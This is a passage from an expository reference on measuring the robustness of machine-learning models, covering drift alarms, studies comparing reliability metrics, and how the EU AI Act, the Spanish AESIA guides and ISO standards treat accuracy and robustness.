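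If a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two windows of n films will differ by chance alone, with an average Wasserstein distance of about 1.8/√n. This is 0.18 for 100 films and 0.018 for 10,000. Even without a shift, an alarm with a fixed limit of 0.1 would therefore usually go off for windows of 100 films and almost never for windows of 10,000.

A permutation test adjusts the limit to the size of the windows. It uses random splits, like the earlier check on old films, but pools the films from both windows first. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the one between the original windows. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, about 5% of windows will cause a false alarm, or about 18 a year with one test a day.

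Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. With 20 independent features, each tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm per window is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by 20 reduces that chance to about 5% but also makes real shifts harder to detect.

Very large windows cause a different problem, because the test detects shifts too small to matter. With two windows of 200 films, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance must reach about 0.14 to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. With two windows of 100,000, 0.006 is enough. A change in average brightness of about 0.015 standard deviations would then trigger the alarm, although it would hardly affect most classifiers. A monitor should therefore report the distance, which measures the size of the change, as well as the p-value, which measures the evidence that something has changed.

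### Do the alarms match lost accuracy?

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift alarms on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, including some taken during the first wave of COVID-19. The monitor combined a compressed version of each image with a classifier's predictions for 14 findings. It compared two windows of data using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which converts each case into a list of features and measures the distance between the two windows' averages. The alarm detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

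In further tests, the researchers changed the mix of patients artificially. The averages of AUROC, F1, precision, recall and the Brier score across all findings were less sensitive to these changes than the drift alarms were. When more of the X-rays came from one hospital site, these averages changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings changed more. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over to do the same. With 4,000 images per window, the alarm detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

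Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. A hospital could also conclude from their results that drift alarms are a poor way to detect lost performance, since the COVID-19 alarm went off without a clear fall in AUROC. However, a real problem may not have shown up in the AUROC, because COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and they warn that drift can also affect such software.

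Drift alarms and lost accuracy sometimes occur together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested a classifier that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its AUROC fell on every new test set, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected drift when the X-ray machines came from a different manufacturer.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alarm can be statistically correct but irrelevant. The experiment used two public chest X-ray classifiers that convert each film into 1,024 internal features. The final layer calculates its outputs as Wh + b, where h is the list of features, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. The researchers added six different changes δ to h, each with Wδ = 0 so that it wouldn't affect any output. The predictions and the Brier score stayed practically the same,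 and an alarm based on the outputs never went off, but one based on the internal features went off for all six changes.

They then altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature alarm went off in 97% of cases and the output alarm in 52%, compared with 3% to 7% for either alarm on unaltered images. They also tested whether the size of a shift predicted the damage, using the average damage from other kinds of alteration as a baseline. The change in average predicted probability predicted the rise in the Brier score well, with less than half the baseline's error, while the feature-based measures did no better than the baseline. For losses in AUROC and F1, the MMD between features had about 40% less error than the baseline, and the change in average probability had over 60% more.

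The best warning measure therefore depends on which kind of damage matters to the user. A hospital that relies on the probabilities might monitor the model's outputs, while one that uses the model to rank patients might learn more from its internal features. The experiment is weaker evidence about real shifts, because the alterations were artificial and both classifiers fell short of the researchers' own minimum AUROC of 0.75. Two other networks exceeded that minimum and gave the same results for changes that didn't affect the outputs. But on those networks, the feature-based measures also predicted the Brier score better than the simple guess did, so their failure to do so in the main experiment may not be general.

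Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to collect new labels. An alarm can also show that the usual sample of labelled cases no longer matches the patients. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 8% for men and 20% for women. A hospital's patients are 90% male, so it checks 90 healthy men and 10 healthy women each month and measures an overall rate of 9.2%. If the proportions reverse and the hospital keeps the same quotas, it will still measure 9.2%, although the true rate has roughly doubled to 18.8%. An alarm that detects the change can prompt the hospital to update its quotas.

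## Comparisons of measures, reviews of practice and official guidance

When researchers have scored the same models on several robustness measures, which model did better has often depended on the measure. Testers therefore cannot simply use the measure that is easiest to compute, and officials who write rules for AI systems have to decide which measures to require or leave the choice to developers.

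### Five measures on the same models

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) scored 521 image models, of which they had trained 287 themselves. The models did one of three tasks: naming animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, or detecting cancer in tissue samples. Each data set includes natural shifts, such as new camera locations, later years or another hospital. Every model received five scores, for which higher is better:

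- Accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.
- Shift robustness is accuracy under shift divided by clean accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and a mild set of artificial corruptions.
- Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the AutoAttack suite divided by clean accuracy, when each colour value may change by up to 3 steps out of 255.
- Calibration is 1 minus twice the average ECE on clean and shifted images.
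- Detection of unfamiliar inputs is the average AUROC of four detectors.

To see whether the scores rise and fall together, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average, and correlated the remainders. For most pairs of scores, one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other (R² below 0.2). The main exception was that better calibrated models tended to be more robust to shift on all three tasks. More accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attack.

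Corso and colleagues call the scores largely independent, which is a little strong, since an R² of 0.2 is a correlation of about 0.45. Subtracting the group averages also removes any gain that a training method brings to several scores at once. On the animal photographs, for example, starting from a network already trained on other images improved shift robustness, calibration and detection together. The low correlations therefore apply to models built in similar ways, and a hospital comparing two very different models may find that one scores better on several measures. The result is also consistent with the straight-line relationship between clean and shifted accuracy described earlier, because dividing by clean accuracy removes much of that relationship.

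Corso and colleagues also average the five scores with equal weights, which can favour a useless model. Suppose half of all tissue samples contain cancer, and we compare a hypothetical classifier with one that calls every sample healthy with 50% confidence.

| Score | Ordinary classifier | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Shift robustness | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 | 1.00 |
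| Calibration | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Detection | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The ordinary classifier ranks higher only if accuracy has nearly twice the weight of each of the other scores. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the average loses detail and that the weights should depend on the application.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that funded the study, concludes that policymakers shouldn't treat reliability as a single property with a single test. Its account differs from the paper's on one point. CSET reports that training on altered copies of images did not clearly improve calibration or detection. In the paper, the best models trained this way on animal photographs improved on every score, and on calibration most of all. The accounts may differ because CSET describes typical models and the paper describes the best ones.

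The study did not include the Brier score, Wasserstein distance or mean squared error. Its detection score averages over thresholds instead of giving error rates at a single threshold. Corso and colleagues mention that a false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate might suit some uses better.

### Equal errors, different readings

Two models can also have matching scores on every measure in a test and still give different predictions. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer air temperature from sensor readings. Both used humidity, but each also used sensors that the other did not. The test data came from a later period, after a gap, so the relationship between the sensor readings and the temperature had time to change.

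The two models had similar MSE in both periods. Their prediction intervals were similarly well calibrated, meaning that the true temperature fell inside them about as often as it should. Adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the inputs also raised their errors similarly. But the difference between their outputs depended on the true temperature, which random error would not explain.

In an invented example, the true temperature is 5 °C on cold days and 25 °C on warm days.

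| | Cold days | Warm days | MSE | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 25 | | 20 |
| Model A | 6 | 24 | 1 | 18 |
| Model B | 4 | 26 | 1 | 22 |

Squaring removes the sign of each error, so MSE can't distinguish models A and B. Someone who replaced A with B would see warm days reported as 2 degrees warmer and cold days as 2 degrees colder, although the weather was the same. A hospital that updated its tumour-measuring model during a patient's treatment could mistake the difference between the two versions for tumour growth.

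Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. A test of measurement stability compares the outputs of two models meant to measure the same thing, given the same observation, whereas a robustness test compares one model's outputs for x and x + δ. Žliobaitė therefore recommends training several versions of a model and reporting how much they disagree as well as their accuracy.

Žliobaitė is right that ordinary tests do not guarantee this kind of stability, but small errors do limit the disagreement. If e₁ and e₂ are the two models' errors on the same case, the average squared disagreement is

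MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 · average(e₁e₂).

Its square root can't exceed the sum of the two RMSEs. Two thermometers that each have an RMSE of 0.1 degrees can therefore disagree by at most 0.2 degrees on this measure. The problem is serious only if the errors are large compared with the differences users want to detect. In the invented example, averaging the signed errors separately for cold and warm days would also have revealed it.

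The experiment used two simple models and one data set, with sensors chosen for the demonstration. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

### A robustness score without labels

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that accuracy under stress mixes a model's skill with its robustness. The paper sets two requirements for a better measure:

- The robustness score must not rise as the shift grows.
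- The score must distinguish models only by how they respond to the shift.

Several measures already discussed fail the first requirement. Precision rose when the X-rays in the opening example became blurred, and ECE can improve under shift if a model was underconfident on clean data. Accuracy usually falls as a shift grows, but it fails the second requirement. A classifier that always gives the same answer is as stable as a perfect classifier but less accurate. This objection applies more to the level of accuracy under stress than to the drop in accuracy, which is zero for both classifiers if the correct labels stay the same.

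The paper's alternative, Posterior Agreement, compares a model's class scores on the original data with its scores on a shifted version, without needing labels. It converts both sets of scores to probabilities using the single temperature that makes them agree most closely.

A simplified example with two classes shows why the temperature matters. For each image, one label is drawn from the original probabilities and one from the shifted probabilities. The agreement is the average logarithm of the chance that the two labels match. If no prediction changes, the agreement is highest when all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the preferred class flips on 10% of images, such extreme probabilities would give those images almost no chance of a match, which would greatly lower the average. When all the scores are equally strong, the best temperature gives the preferred class a probability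 of about 0.95 if 10% of images flip and about 0.82 if 30% flip. The highest possible agreement falls as more predictions flip.

The researchers tested the measure on attacked images and on images with different visual properties. They report that it distinguished models better than accuracy did and detected a shift even when only a few images had changed. They also used it to decide when to stop training, which made the chosen models rely less on misleading shortcuts in the data.

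Posterior Agreement meets the paper's second requirement because it does not measure skill. The constant classifier gets a top score, and so does any model that confidently makes the same mistakes before and after the shift. Posterior Agreement therefore measures stability, and a user still needs accuracy or error rates. It also assumes that the two data sets contain the same underlying signal. This is true of an image and its attacked copy, but X-rays of different patients at two hospitals are not paired in this way.

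### What medical studies test

"Robustness" has even more meanings in practice than in these proposals. In their review, Balendran and colleagues found eight in studies of medical models. Four concern changes or gaps in what a model receives: altered inputs, missing data, data from elsewhere, and attacks. The other four concern errors in the training labels, rare classes, the choice of input features, and the choice and training of the model itself. Researchers studying these last four usually train several models and compare them, while a stress test keeps one model fixed. One team can therefore call a model robust after retraining it with different settings, and another after blurring its test images.

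Researchers also test for different problems depending on the type of data. They tested attacks in 22% of the applications to images and 7% of those to physiological signals such as heart recordings. Only one study attacked written clinical notes. They tested missing data mostly with clinical records, in 20% of such applications. Balendran and colleagues explain that an attack is supposed to leave an input looking the same to a person, which makes more sense for an image than for a table of numbers. But someone could also falsify an entry in a patient's record, so the rarity of such tests doesn't mean there is no risk.

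Rare classes received the least attention, making up 3% of the 526 combinations in the review. This is worrying because many diseases are rare, and a false negative rate estimated from a few sick patients is very uncertain.

The review included only studies that addressed robustness, so these percentages don't show how often developers test medical models for it. Xian and colleagues' earlier finding that nearly a third of large biomedical models had no robustness assessment is more informative on that question.

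### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will soon give developers less freedom to skip such tests. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some that affect people's health or jobs, to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and resist attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples.

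Article 15 specifies no metrics or thresholds and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to the accuracy guide from the Spanish supervisor AESIA, an annex to the Act requires developers to document how they measured accuracy and robustness, justify their choice of metrics, and report accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used. They must also describe how they will monitor performance after the system goes on sale.

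These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

A single threshold for all applications would be hard to justify. Corso and colleagues point out that aviation rules can require a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour, while medicine accepts far more failures when the alternative is also risky. Testing alone couldn't confirm the aviation figure, because the earlier rule for samples without errors would require about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or over 340,000 years for a single system.

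### The Spanish guide

In December 2025, AESIA (2025) published a non-binding guide to the Act's robustness requirement. The guide came out of a pilot programme with companies and authorities, and AESIA offers it as practical help until European standards are ready.

AESIA asks developers to set robustness targets, choose metrics, plan and run experiments, interpret the results, and repeat the process until the system meets the targets. Developers should record the minimum acceptable values in the documentation. They must also provide a way to alert a person, shut the system down, or both if the system can't maintain those values.

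An annex lists metrics for different kinds of model, beyond those in the accuracy guide. For classifiers, they include the confusion matrix and metrics derived from it, precision-recall and ROC curves, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) and F1. For numerical predictions, they include the largest error and the correlation between predicted and true values. The guide's treatment of the four measures in this reference varies widely.

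| Measure | Where the robustness guide mentions it |
|---|---|
| False positive and false negative rates | In the metric list, through the confusion matrix |
| Mean squared error | In the metric list, confused with RMSE, and in a list of calibration measures |
| Brier score | Only in the glossary, to explain another measure |
| Wasserstein distance | Only in an example of adversarial training |

The metric list has an entry called "Mean Squared Error (RMSE)" but describes it as the square root of the average squared error, which is RMSE. This is probably a slip, because the glossary defines the two separately, but it could matter in a contract or a safety file. An RMSE limit of 4 mm allows a mean squared error of 16 mm², four times as much as an MSE limit of 4 mm².

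The guide may also include the Brier score under another name. A second annex lists MSE among the measures of calibration, and the MSE of predicted probabilities is the Brier score. But the guide doesn't make this connection, and its glossary describes MSE only for numerical predictions, so a developer could easily follow the guide without scoring a model's probabilities under stress.

Most of the listed metrics are ordinary performance measures, which measure robustness only if the developer computes them on stressed data. The list doesn't include robust accuracy or attack success rate. However, AESIA recommends separate tests with altered inputs, such as blurred images or images with water droplets on the lens.

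### AUROC and the false reports

AESIA warns that AUROC may be unsuitable for imbalanced data because it doesn't correctly reflect the ratio of false positives to true positives. The warning is sound if the user needs to know how many alarms are false, since AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. But that independence is an advantage for a tester who wants to know whether a model still ranks cases correctly after positives become rarer.

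AESIA gives the example of a system that helps Spanish police identify false crime reports. It stresses that treating a genuine report as false is the more serious error, but in its accuracy guide it selects AUROC as a metric for the system. AUROC doesn't give the rate of that error at the threshold the police would use.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 reports are false, and the system flags 80% of the false reports and 5% of the genuine ones. It then flags 160 false reports and 490 genuine ones, so about three quarters of the people whose reports it flags have told the truth. Reporting the false positive rate and the number of genuine reports flagged would show this.

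The robustness guide tests the same system by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report and checking how much the output varies. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but a random change can alter a report's meaning, for instance by replacing the word "not", so a different output may be correct. Random changes are also a weak test of how well the system handles false reports worded carefully to get past it.

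The guide also recommends estimating performance from a model's confidence when the true outcomes are unavailable, and repeats a claim that one software tool can fully capture the effect of data drift on accuracy. This advice needs care because, as shown earlier, no estimate of this kind can work under every concept shift.

### International and European standards

For more detailed methods, AESIA refers developers to ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of the methods, and Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal ones. The guide distinguishes three approaches:

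- Statistical methods estimate whether a score reaches a target, with a stated level of confidence.
- Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement.
- Formal methods try to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, as in the earlier discussion of certified accuracy.

The guide also uses four criteria to describe what a developer might prove. Stability means the output stays within set limits over a range of inputs. Sensitivity is how much the output changes as the inputs change. Relevance is how much each input affects the output, which helps people check that a model relies on the right evidence. Reachability is whether a system that acts in several steps can reach a desired state or a dangerous one.

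The guide uses "sensitivity" in two senses, which can cause confusion. One is the true positive rate, and high sensitivity is good in that sense but may be bad in the other.

These criteria don't specify how robust a system should be. A developer might prove that a classifier still recognises a car in an image rotated by 5 degrees, but somebody has to decide whether 5 degrees is enough. The proof also covers only the images tested. AESIA recommends extending such local proofs to as many images as possible and, where the technology allows, seeking guarantees for the whole range of expected inputs.

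The most important European document will probably be prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development and expected it to become the main standard for assessing both properties under the Act. If it becomes a harmonised standard, developers who follow it can presume that they meet the requirements it covers. When it announced its guides, AESIA (2025) said it would update them as standards developed and once the amending law was approved.

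### General or specific standards?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards give developers too little direction, because the relevant stresses and the performance a system must maintain under them depend on the use, the data and the model. They propose a layered system in which general standards would set common terms and principles, and standards for particular fields would identify the risks and suitable tests. Developers could add new tests to a shared collection of methods without waiting for the standards to be revised.

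The study of 521 models found that, among similar models, a good score on one measure does little to predict scores on the others. CSET draws a similar conclusion from the study. A test that suits a tumour classifier may also miss the main danger in another application. In content moderation, for example, people have a strong incentive to alter images to get them past the filter.

The main argument for general standards is that, without them, developers can choose their own stress, attack and formula. Some will choose those that make their models look good, and buyers can't compare products tested in different ways. RobustBench shows how much a common test can help, even when developers are honest. Its standard attacks exposed weaknesses in defences that had seemed strong only because they had been tested with weak attacks. General standards also cover new uses that don't yet have a specific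 standard.

General and specific standards conflict less if they cover different things. A general standard could require every developer to report the same unchanged model's clean and stressed scores, the exact formula, the strength of the stress, the number of independent cases and the threshold. These requirements don't depend on whether the model reads X-rays or police reports. A specific standard could then say which scanners, patient groups or attacks to include, and how many missed cancers or wrongly doubted witnesses are acceptable.

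This division would still leave difficult choices to the people who write the specific standards. A strict limit on missed cancers, for instance, may require a threshold at which many more healthy women are called back, and no statistical measure can determine how many are too many. In fields without a specific standard, a general rule that developers must justify their choice of stress and metric would give them somewhere to start, but it is useful only if someone with access to the data checks the justification.
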